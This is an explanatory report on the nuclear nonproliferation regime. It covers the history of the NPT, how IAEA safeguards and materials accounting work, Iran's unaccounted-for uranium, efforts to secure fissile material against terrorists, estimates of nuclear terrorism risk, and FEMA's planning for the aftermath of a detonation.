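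### From the Baruch Plan to the treaty

Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority, rather than national governments, would have owned or managed every facility that could make bomb material. The plan drew on a State Department report, which concluded that inspectors could not reliably police national plants, for much the same reason that centrifuge plants cause concern today. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working, and wanted no country to be able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto.

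The United States then tried secrecy, and stopped sharing nuclear information even with Britain, its wartime partner. After the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs anyway, President Eisenhower took nearly the opposite approach with Atoms for Peace, which offered other countries reactors, fuel and training if they promised to use them peacefully. The IAEA, which began work in 1957, was meant to promote nuclear technology and check that nobody misused it.

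Sharing civilian nuclear technology made it easier for states to break their promise not to build weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programs, especially if they also faced military threats. Some may have sought help because they already wanted a bomb, so the statistics alone don't prove that assistance caused the programs.

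The Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 turned these promises into a general bargain. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They agreed not to help others get the bomb. All other members agreed not to acquire one and to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

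India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, but safeguards in those three countries cover only particular materials and facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states voluntarily offer some of their civilian sites for inspection.

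### What changed after India and Iraq

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Exporters had already been working on the trigger list that came out that year, but the test persuaded them they needed stricter rules. It also led France, which had stayed outside the treaty, to join their effort.

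Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, exporters should show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, and should require safeguards and physical protection for what they do sell. Under American pressure, France dropped plans in the late 1970s to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. In 1992 the group extended its controls to ordinary industrial goods with nuclear uses, such as certain machine tools, and made safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material a condition of major sales. The guidelines are not legally binding, and in 2008 the group exempted India from the safeguards condition.

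Iraq exposed a different gap. It had joined the treaty and accepted safeguards, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment program, part of it at a research center the IAEA had visited regularly. Before the war, inspectors had checked the material Iraq declared and had little power to look for anything else.

The IAEA responded with a reform program in 1993 and the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that adopts the protocol has to report much more, including uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. It also has to let inspectors visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces there for traces of uranium or plutonium. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the protocol allows the agency to conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, not only the material it has declared. But countries can refuse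 to sign the protocol, and the IAEA's head of safeguards has conceded that the agency cannot guarantee it will find every secret site.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are meant to catch governments diverting their own material, while each country is responsible for guarding its material against thieves. The system begins with a declaration. The government tells the IAEA how a plant is designed and how much material it holds, and inspectors check the building against the drawings. The operator then records everything that enters and leaves. At the end of each accounting period, usually a year, it stops to measure what is actually there, and the books should balance:

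material unaccounted for = starting stock + additions − removals − ending stock

Inspectors count, weigh and sample some of the material themselves, because an operator could falsify the records, replace real fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another plant on the day of the inspection. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens between visits.

How large a loss inspectors need to detect, and how soon, depends on what a state could do with the material. The IAEA's significant quantity is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for manufacturing losses, and a skilled designer may need less. For low-enriched uranium, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, plutonium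 in spent fuel in one to three months, and low-enriched uranium in three to twelve months.

The International Atomic Energy Agency traditionally aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. It can relax these deadlines where it has found no sign of secret activities. If a discrepancy remains, the agency can ask for explanations and more access. Its board can then declare the country in noncompliance and refer the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states can veto action.

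### What the accounts can miss

At a power reactor, inspectors mostly count sealed bundles of fuel and can investigate if one is missing. A reprocessing plant handles plutonium as liquids and powders, some of which sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste, so the plant's records never exactly match the amount it measures, even when nobody has taken any.

At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent, the standard the IAEA expects of such plants, amounts to 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities.

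That 80 kilograms is a standard deviation, so larger discrepancies would sometimes appear by chance. If inspectors accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, they should raise the alarm when about 132 kilograms or more seem to be missing (1.645 × 80). An operator who took 8 kilograms over the year would increase the chance of an alarm only from 5 percent to about 6 percent. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss would have to be about 263 kilograms (3.29 × 80), enough for about 33 bombs.

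Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at MIT, made a similar calculation in 1990 for Japan's planned reprocessing plant at Rokkasho and arrived at 246 kilograms. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, found that large discrepancies had gone unresolved for years. By 1994 a Japanese plant making plutonium fuel could not account for about 69 kilograms. The operator said the plutonium was stuck in the equipment and spent $100 million cleaning and replacing that equipment, after which the shortfall fell below 10 kilograms. A pipe at the British plant Thorp leaked for eight months before the accounts gave the first sign of a problem. By then most of the liquid, which held an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium, had escaped into the surrounding cell.

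More frequent measurement makes sudden losses easier to detect. If the error remains 1 percent of the material that has passed through since the last count, monthly counts would have an error of about 7 kilograms and would very probably reveal a sudden loss of 22 kilograms. But 22 kilograms is still nearly three significant quantities, and an operator who took less than a kilogram a month could hide the loss within the measurement error.

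Japan's government answers that inspectors do not rely on accounting alone, according to CNIC's *Data*, a plutonium inventory from a Japanese antinuclear group. Seals and cameras can reveal a diversion too small for measurements to detect, because the operator has to move the plutonium out of the building. This is a fair answer, and none of the discrepancies Lyman describes turned out to be a secret weapons program. But confidence in a large reprocessing plant then depends on surveillance as much as on measurement. Few countries have such plants, and the supplier guidelines have helped keep the number low.

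### Two ways around the controls

Six countries built nuclear weapons in the 23 years before the treaty opened for signature, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Only four more have done so in the 58 years since: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

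Kennedy was describing a possibility that worried him, so having nine nuclear states does not prove that controls prevented 6 to 16 more. The slower pace of spread is more informative, because the number of countries with the industry needed to build nuclear weapons grew during the same period.

Pakistan got around the supplier controls. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch company that served the European enrichment consortium Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and supplier lists home to Pakistan, which bought many of the parts piecemeal from Western firms. From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and it also gave Libya a bomb design. A factory in Malaysia, which did not belong to the suppliers' group, made some of the network's parts, which were shipped through Dubai. In October 2003, American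 and allied authorities intercepted a shipment on its way to Libya. Libya gave up its program that December.

The controls still delayed these buyers. Libya spent years and tens of millions of dollars without enriching a useful amount of uranium, while Pakistan, which had far more engineers, succeeded. Supplier controls worked best against countries that could not make or repair enrichment machines themselves.

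Safeguards detected North Korea's cheating but did not stop it. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It said it had separated plutonium only once, in a small amount, but the IAEA's samples pointed to several rounds of separation. When the agency asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, North Korea announced it would leave the treaty.

After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. A 1994 deal between the two countries froze North Korean plutonium production for eight years. The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Better measurements would not have led China, its main trading partner, to apply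 enough pressure to threaten the regime's survival, or protected Seoul from North Korean artillery in a war.

### Did the treaty itself cause restraint?

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have sought nuclear weapons less often than nonmembers, but countries with no interest in a bomb are also the most likely to sign. Suppose 80 of 100 countries have no interest, and all of them join. The other 20 are tempted, and half of them join. Half of the tempted countries in each group then start a weapons program, which makes 5 of 90 members and 5 of 10 nonmembers. The rate is nine times higher among nonmembers, even though the treaty has no effect in this example.

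Jo and Gartzke's *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007) found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start weapons programs, even after controlling for threats, technology and wealth. But it did not find that the treaty had reduced proliferation across the international system as a whole. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) dealt more directly with the selection problem, which is that states less interested in nuclear weapons may be more likely to join. It used countries' records of joining other treaties to estimate their willingness to make such commitments. After controlling for that willingness, it still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

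This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty matters. It does not settle the question, because a government that readily signs treaties can still have private reasons for or against building a bomb. Only about twenty countries have seriously tried to build one, so reclassifying a few cases could change the results.

The main rival explanation is that American protection made a national bomb unnecessary. Bleek and Lorber (2014) found in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* that countries with a guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Protection also gave the United States leverage, and American pressure stopped weapons programs in South Korea and Taiwan that treaty membership had not. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while it was pursuing a bomb, and backed down after the United States put the alliance and civilian nuclear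 cooperation in question. Taiwan had been a member for 18 years when the United States made it shut down its program in 1988.

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) extends this argument to countries without a formal guarantee. Miller argues that countries that depended on the United States rarely started weapons programs once it began threatening, in the late 1970s, to cut off aid to proliferators. The visible failures of sanctions involve countries that had less to lose, which makes sanctions look weaker than they are.

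Alliances don't explain every case, since Sweden, Switzerland and Egypt gave up pursuing nuclear weapons without an American guarantee. The explanations also overlap. Washington could press South Korea and Taiwan more easily because both had accepted legal obligations, and inspections in Taiwan gave it early evidence of suspicious activity. The treaty probably reduced proliferation, but much of its effect depended on a powerful country's willingness to enforce it. No one knows how much of that effect would remain without American enforcement, because the United States has always supported the treaty.

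### Iran since the 2025 strikes

Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in a 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and that year it also started enriching to 60 percent. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on June 22.

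The IAEA last estimated, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent when the attacks began. That much uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The table of enrichment work shows that uranium at 60 percent needs little further work to reach 90 percent, and a plant small enough to hide could do it.

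The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but the uranium is unaccounted for. The agency and Western governments believe most of it is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Iran had stored at least some of it in tunnels at Isfahan, and in early 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic around an entrance. Inspectors would normally check such material every month, but they have not been able to since June 2025.

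IAEA inspectors have never seen a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran declared the day before the bombing. They had planned to visit on June 13. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, though diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels.

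Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in September 2025, but Iran declared them void in November after the agency's board passed another resolution against it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

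Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit, but not while Trump is threatening more attacks. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) also reports that Iran worries that inspectors' findings will leak, and has complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its program. An accurate list of where the uranium is would help an attacker choose targets. The IAEA maintains that a country cannot suspend safeguards under any circumstances, and the four Western powers on its board see no technical obstacle to inspections.

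Inspections had not stopped Iran from accumulating the uranium, and bombing removed most of its known capacity to enrich more. But the IAEA can no longer give any information on the stockpile's size or location. The strikes have probably made it harder for Iran to build a bomb and less likely that anyone would notice in time if it tried. Iran remains a member of the treaty, although Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) describes it as undecided about staying.

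### The 2026 conference and the unequal bargain

The dispute over Iran also helped prevent agreement at the treaty's latest review conference, which members hold about every five years to assess progress. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks in New York negotiating an eight-page document. The United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on Iran's safeguarded sites. On May 22, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, gave up on reaching a consensus.

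The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and Viet called the result disastrous. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, draws the narrower lesson that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. The treaty's obligations and inspections do not depend on a final document, and the conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also failed to produce one. Still, three failures in a row are a bad sign for any reform that needs everyone's consent.

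Iran's objection is part of an older complaint that the bargain is unequal. Five countries may keep their weapons indefinitely, while the treaty's other members must accept inspections. India stayed outside the treaty and built a bomb, and the suppliers later gave it an exemption. Disarmament talks have stalled, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

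Defenders of the Nonproliferation Treaty reply that countries without nuclear weapons gain the most from it. Brazil is safer if Argentina has no bomb, and inspections let each country check on the other without starting a weapons program of its own. Members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, knowing it was unequal. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has also fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000.

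The reply explains why countries stay in the treaty, but the nuclear powers still have to keep their side of the bargain. Most of the reduction in warheads came from the end of the Cold War, and China is now adding to its arsenal. The resentment also has practical effects. Brazil has refused to sign the Additional Protocol, arguing that countries without nuclear weapons should not take on new duties while the nuclear powers make so little progress on disarmament.

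## Keeping fissile material from terrorists

IAEA inspectors look for governments that divert their own uranium or plutonium. They do little to stop an employee from stealing some, which became a serious possibility when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Over the next 25 years, the United States and its partners paid to dilute, remove or lock up hundreds of tons of weapons material. No terrorist group is publicly known to have obtained enough for a bomb. The programs' contribution to this is hard to measure because analysts' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than a million.

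### What changed after 1991

The Soviet Union had protected its nuclear material mainly by controlling people. Nuclear workers lived in closed cities under police surveillance, and a thief had almost no way to reach a foreign buyer. After 1991 the borders opened and wages arrived months late. About 600 metric tons of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium sat outside weapons, often in buildings with no radiation detector at the exit.

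In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch institute near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium, a little at a time. The institute expected to lose about 3 percent of its material in processing, and Smirnov stayed within that margin, so its records never showed a theft. Police found the uranium by chance when they arrested his acquaintances for stealing batteries. A military investigator said potatoes were better guarded than the submarine fuel at a shipyard near Murmansk, where a naval officer stole 4.5 kilograms in 1993.

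Terrorists are also harder to deter than governments, because a group without territory offers little to retaliate against. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had tried to get nuclear weapons before the attack, and al Qaeda tried later. Deterrence still works on governments that might supply terrorists, because a ruler who gave them a bomb would risk destruction if investigators traced it back. The main concern is therefore theft.

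### Diluting and removing the material

In late 1991 Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The Nunn-Lugar program cost the Pentagon roughly $8 billion over two decades. It helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles. The Energy Department separately paid for fences, cameras and better accounting at Russian nuclear sites. Russia never opened its warhead assembly plants to the Americans, so it alone handled security there.

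The largest reduction came from a 1993 agreement under which Russia diluted 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from its weapons and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. By the time deliveries ended in 2013, Russia had earned about $17 billion. At 25 kilograms per bomb, the uranium was enough for 20,000 bombs, which works out to about $850,000 per bomb. American power companies needed fuel anyway, and for much of that time the Russian uranium supplied about a tenth of US electricity.

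Dilution works especially well against terrorists because they have no enrichment plant, whereas a government with centrifuges could enrich the reactor fuel again. The same reasoning supports converting research reactors from highly enriched uranium to fuel enriched to just under 20 percent. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* reports that 111 research reactors and medical isotope plants had converted or shut down by September 2025. After conversion, a university or medical isotope plant no longer needs to keep bomb material, but somebody still has to collect the old fuel. Conversion also doesn't reduce military stocks.

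Collecting fissile material can be quick. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a factory in Kazakhstan. Bunn (2020) reports in *The danger of nuclear terrorism and what can be done about it* that more than half of the countries that once had weapons-usable material have given it all up. The remaining stocks are in hundreds of buildings in about 22 countries, and Bunn thinks governments have already carried out most of the removals that were politically and technically feasible.

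### Resolution 1540 and the summits

In April 2004, soon after A. Q. Khan's smuggling network was exposed, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It obliges every country to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to guard and account for the materials. This closed a legal gap, since the Nonproliferation Treaty binds only governments that join it. But the resolution doesn't define the "appropriate effective" measures it requires, and the committee that oversees it cannot inspect sites or punish countries.

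President Obama invited national leaders to a Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in 2010 and asked each to bring a specific promise. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. By the White House's count, countries removed or disposed of about 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium during those years, enough for 150 bombs. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) puts spending on nuclear security over the period at billions of dollars, including money for new detection systems and better protection of sites.

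The 3.8 tons were less than 1 percent of what Russia diluted, but much of the material came from civilian laboratories, which are usually easier to rob than weapons depots. The summits produced no binding security standard. A treaty amendment that took effect in May 2016 requires countries to protect civilian nuclear material, but lets them decide most of the details and excludes military stocks, which are much larger.

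### Guards, borders and police

Fences and armed guards can stop outsiders, but insiders committed the known thefts of weapons-usable material, according to Bunn. Accounting can reveal that material is missing, but the Luch case shows how a patient employee can get around it. Background checks have limits too. Investigators never identified who sabotaged a turbine at Belgium's Doel nuclear plant in 2014, but they did learn that a contractor who had passed a security review and worked in a vital area of the plant had left in 2012 to fight in Syria.

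Radiation monitors at ports and border crossings can detect plutonium and the strong radioactive sources that hospitals use. Highly enriched uranium is much harder to detect, and a smuggler can avoid a crossing that has a monitor. The Department of Energy reports that most seizures happen between official crossings or inside a country, during police investigations. The department has therefore moved toward equipping police and patrols, which typically costs a fifth as much as installing fixed monitors.

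Police and intelligence officers have been good at catching amateurs, often by posing as buyers. In 2006 Georgian authorities arrested Oleg Khinsagov, a Russian who was carrying 100 grams of 89 percent enriched uranium as a sample and claimed to have kilograms more. But a disciplined group that recruits its own insider would never meet an undercover buyer. Investigators also have to know whom to watch. Before the Tokyo attack, Aum Shinrikyo had a chemical weapons factory and about $1 billion, and American intelligence agencies were not following it.

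### Known thefts and seizures

Countries reported 4,626 incidents involving nuclear or other radioactive material to the IAEA from 1993 through 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only 359 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, and 14 percent of all incidents involved nuclear material. Many of the rest were cases such as a medical source ending up in scrap metal. Most seizures of material that could be used in a weapon involved grams, and the last seizure of kilograms was in 1994.

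Bunn counts about 20 seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium over 25 years, when about 300 sites held such material. That is about one seizure every 15 months, or one for every 375 years that a site operated. This rate probably overstates today's risk of theft, because most of the material came from Russia and several seizures may trace back to a single theft.

The political scientist John Mueller thinks the danger of nuclear terrorism is greatly exaggerated. In a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, he writes that all known thefts of highly enriched uranium total less than 16 pounds, that a crude bomb would need more than 100, and that none of the thieves had a buyer waiting.

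The main reason to doubt that total is that thefts can go unnoticed. In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (2009) cites Bunn's testimony that, for nearly all the stolen material police had seized, nobody had noticed it was missing. The known thefts are therefore a minimum, and a successful buyer would be the least likely to appear in the records. But thirty years without a large seizure or an attack make it hard to believe that terrorists have long had enough material for a bomb.

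### Twenty steps in a row

Mueller's best-known argument is that a plot has to go right too many times. The terrorists must corrupt insiders, get the uranium out of the country, recruit skilled people without arousing suspicion, equip a workshop, build a bomb that works and smuggle it to the target. He counts 20 steps and puts the chance of completing them all at worse than one in a million. An even chance at every step gives almost exactly that, but the result is very sensitive to the odds at each one:

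| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million |
| 33% | 1 in 3.5 billion |

Allison objects that some steps are unnecessary, such as having a technically skilled team waiting in the target country. He also objects that a group would have finished other steps before it tried to get material, so those steps should be given a 100 percent chance of success. Each step removed from the even-odds calculation doubles the estimated chance of success. With five fewer steps, it is about 1 in 33,000. The objection about finished steps is fair only if the calculation starts with groups that are ready to acquire material, and there would be fewer of those.

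Multiplying the averages also assumes that a group that succeeds at one step is no more likely to succeed at the next. Suppose one group in ten is very capable and has a 90 percent chance of success at each step, while the other nine have a 46 percent chance. The average across all ten is still about 50 percent at each step. But the average chance of completing every step is now 1.2 percent, more than 12,000 times Mueller's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the one capable group. A group can also retry some steps. A machinist who ruins a part can make another, although a conspirator who recruits an informer may get no second chance.

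The dependence between steps sometimes helps the defender. A larger team has a better chance of building a working bomb, but it includes more people who might talk. In *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), the security analyst Michael Levi based a strategy on such difficulties. In his view, an imperfect defense can still be useful because terrorists are imperfect too. In a review of the book, *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Potter credits Levi with neither hyping nor discounting the threat.

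If guards, border checks, police and intelligence agencies each stopped one plot in three, together they would stop about 80 percent. That calculation also assumes that the defenses work independently, but terrorists choose their route after studying them, and someone with a friend in the security service might get past several at once. This objection weakens Mueller's number more than Levi's strategy, because additional layers can still help when the exact percentage is wrong.

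### Does the probability matter?

In 2004 Allison put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within a decade at more than 50 percent if governments did no more than they were already doing. The physicist Richard Garwin told Congress in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was perhaps 20 percent a year. Arms Control Wonk's *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007) objected that this compounds to nearly 90 percent over ten years. At 20 percent a year, the chance of no such explosion in the nineteen years since then would have been about 1 percent, so Garwin's estimate was almost certainly too high. Allison's forecast is harder to judge because governments did do more. Mueller points out that Allison had made a similar forecast in 1995 about the years before 2000.

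Bunn's 2020 lecture estimates the risk of nuclear terrorism under two sets of assumptions. The pessimistic set is close to his 2006 example and gives a ten-year probability of 27 percent. The optimistic set gives 0.78 percent. It assumes one terrorist group instead of two, a 10 percent chance per year that the group tries instead of 30 percent, and lower odds of success at every later stage. The annual risk differs by a factor of 40, and the largest part of that gap comes from how often groups try.

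The evidence on the risk of nuclear terrorism is thin. Bunn describes an al Qaeda nuclear program that reported to the group's deputy leader and tested conventional explosives in the desert. Mueller cites files from an al Qaeda computer showing that the group set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for work on unconventional weapons, apparently none of it nuclear. Downes and Hobbs conclude that the probability of nuclear terrorism can't be meaningfully estimated. Models of it rely on analysts' guesses about terrorists' decisions, which a good model should explain. Downes and Hobbs would use such models to find out where experts disagree.

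*More Nuclear Terrorism*, by Lewis, summarizes an online debate in which Levi and Allison agreed that the exact probability of an attack was not very important, because even a small chance of a catastrophe justifies action. This is true only within limits. If an attack would cost $4 trillion, as Bunn assumed in 2006, the expected loss is about $126 billion a year on his pessimistic assumptions and $3 billion on his optimistic ones. Either figure could justify a large program. With Mueller's one-in-a-million odds of success and Bunn's 0.6 attempts a year, the expected loss is $2.4 million a year, less than the cost of protecting a few buildings. But Mueller's figure assumes that the steps in an attack are independent, so it is a poor reason to cut the budget.

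### After cooperation with Russia

The original Nunn-Lugar agreement with Russia expired in 2013. Russia seized Crimea the following year, and late in 2014 it told the United States that it would end most joint work on nuclear security. It also stayed away from the last nuclear security summit. According to Bunn, almost no cooperation remained by 2020, so Americans can no longer check whether Russian sites maintain the equipment the United States helped install. At the time, Bunn considered Iran a small part of the terrorism problem because it had very little highly enriched uranium. Iran has since produced the 440.9 kilograms that inspectors cannot now account for.

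The Energy Department's request for fiscal 2027 would keep total nonproliferation spending nearly level but move money away from protecting material abroad:

| Program | 2026 enacted ($ million) | 2027 request ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor conversion and uranium supply | 143 | 118 |
| Removing and eliminating material | 38 | 69 |
| Security at foreign nuclear sites | 86 | 61 |
| Detecting nuclear smuggling | 181 | 136 |
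| Counterterrorism and counterproliferation | 498 | 651 |
| All nonproliferation programs | 2,367 | 2,390 |

The department says the cuts to reactor conversion and foreign site security are partly because Congress provided more than requested for 2026, and the extra money will pay for work in 2027. The removal program plans to remove or confirm the disposal of 15 kilograms of weapons-usable material that year, and to send mobile equipment to Norway to dilute the country's remaining highly enriched uranium. The request for nuclear weapons, by comparison, rises from $20.4 billion to $27.4 billion.

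Both countries have also backed away from disposing of their plutonium. In October 2025 President Putin signed a law ending an agreement that required Russia and the United States to each dispose of 34 metric tons from their weapons programs. The Trump administration has halted most of the American effort to dilute and bury surplus plutonium, and has identified 19.7 metric tons that companies could use as reactor fuel. By the IAEA's measure, 19.7 tons is enough for about 2,500 bombs. Each company that takes some will add at least one more site to guard.

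## Planning for a single terrorist nuclear detonation

A terrorist bomb of about 10 kilotons would be two-thirds as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. If it exploded at street level it could kill tens of thousands of people, but most of the city would still be standing, and hospitals and fire departments elsewhere in the country could help. In a war between the superpowers, many of them would have been under attack themselves. Since 2009 the US government has published detailed guidance for the aftermath of a single explosion. Its main advice is to get people indoors within about ten minutes and keep them there for up to a day.

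### The damage and fallout zones

FEMA's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* (2022) divides the affected area into five zones. Responders identify three by visible damage and two by measuring radiation.

| Zone | Extent for 10 kilotons at ground level | Conditions | Rescue work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe damage | Out to half a mile | Few buildings stand and very few people survive | None at first, except for known survivors |
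| Moderate damage | Half a mile to 1 mile | Concrete buildings stand, most wooden houses do not, and fires spread | First priority |
| Light damage | 1 to 3 miles | Nearly all windows break; most injuries are minor | Most of the injured can wait |
| Dangerous radiation | Up to tens of miles downwind | More than 10 roentgens an hour outdoors | Short, planned missions only |
| Hot zone | Up to hundreds of miles downwind | 0.01 to 10 roentgens an hour | Normal rescue work, with radiation monitors |

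A circle with a three-mile radius covers about 28 square miles, or 6 percent of the city of Los Angeles's land area. The fallout reaches much farther than the blast but covers only part of the blast area, so many of the injured would be in places with little radiation. The dangerous radiation zone grows for an hour or two and may shrink to a mile or two within a day.

The Cold War shelter program assumed some warning and a stay of up to two weeks. Terrorists would probably give no warning, so people would have to use whatever building they were in or could reach on foot. They could also leave much sooner, because there would be uncontaminated areas and working towns a few miles away.

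### The first 72 hours

The first step is to alert every phone, radio and television station within 50 miles with the message "Get Inside, Stay Inside, Stay Tuned." FEMA wants officials to write the message beforehand and decide who can send it if the mayor is dead or unreachable. People should go to a basement or the middle of a large building and stay for 12 to 24 hours, unless fire, collapse or a medical emergency forces them out. Broken windows matter little because the walls and floors still block much of the radiation. Anyone caught in the fallout should take off their outer clothes and shoes and wipe exposed skin.

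A car or a wooden house without a basement is a poor shelter, and staying there can be a mistake. Michael Dillon of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, modeled when people should move to something better. Physics Today's *Reassessing the strategy to survive a nuclear explosion* (2014) reports his finding that moving at once may be best if a much better shelter is less than five minutes away. According to KSL, a Utah broadcaster, Dillon estimated that such moves could save 10,000 to 100,000 lives, depending on the city. FEMA's current advice is harder to fit into a phone alert than "stay inside": people whose building only halves the dose should leave within 30 minutes of the explosion if a good shelter is within a 15-minute journey.

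Firefighters and police also shelter at first. Those with radiation meters report readings by radio, which officials combine with computer models to map the fallout. Where the level outdoors is below 10 roentgens an hour, crews can go out to fight fires, clear routes and treat the injured, starting in the moderate damage zone. The guideline is that a rescuer should receive no more than 25 rem while saving lives, or 10 rem while protecting property. (A rem measures radiation dose to the body, and for fallout it is about equal to a roentgen.)

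Evacuation happens in stages. People who are threatened by fire, need urgent care or have poor shelter in heavy fallout go first, within 12 hours if possible. Uninjured people with good shelter, food and water go last. They should wait until someone has cleared a route and measured the radiation along it, then travel at right angles to the path of the fallout where they can. Outside the fallout area, officials can tell people that it is safe to go out.

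For most of this time the city would depend on its own responders and its neighbors. FEMA tells planners to assume that no significant federal help will reach the scene for 24 to 72 hours, although federal scientists could send fallout maps almost immediately. HSDL's *Planning for the First 72 Hours After a Nuclear Detonation* describes a companion guide that divides the work into five missions and ten tactics. The first tactic is again to alert people to get inside.

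### Sheltering compared with leaving at once

In the 2000s experts disagreed about what people should do. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, criticized the government's public advice because it conflicted with a study by RAND, a policy research organization. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Key Response Planning* (2009), by Brooke Buddemeier and Dillon, compared the two strategies in simulated 10-kiloton explosions in downtown Washington and downtown Los Angeles. They took the weather from one real day for each city, calculated the radiation in more than 500,000 grid squares, and added up what a person would receive:

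total dose = dose in the shelter until departure + dose on the way out

In the Washington case, the Capitol is 1.6 miles from the explosion and directly in the path of the fallout, most of which arrives after about ten minutes. A person outdoors would receive 300 rem in less than 15 minutes. That dose kills 30 to 50 percent of healthy adults if they are not treated.

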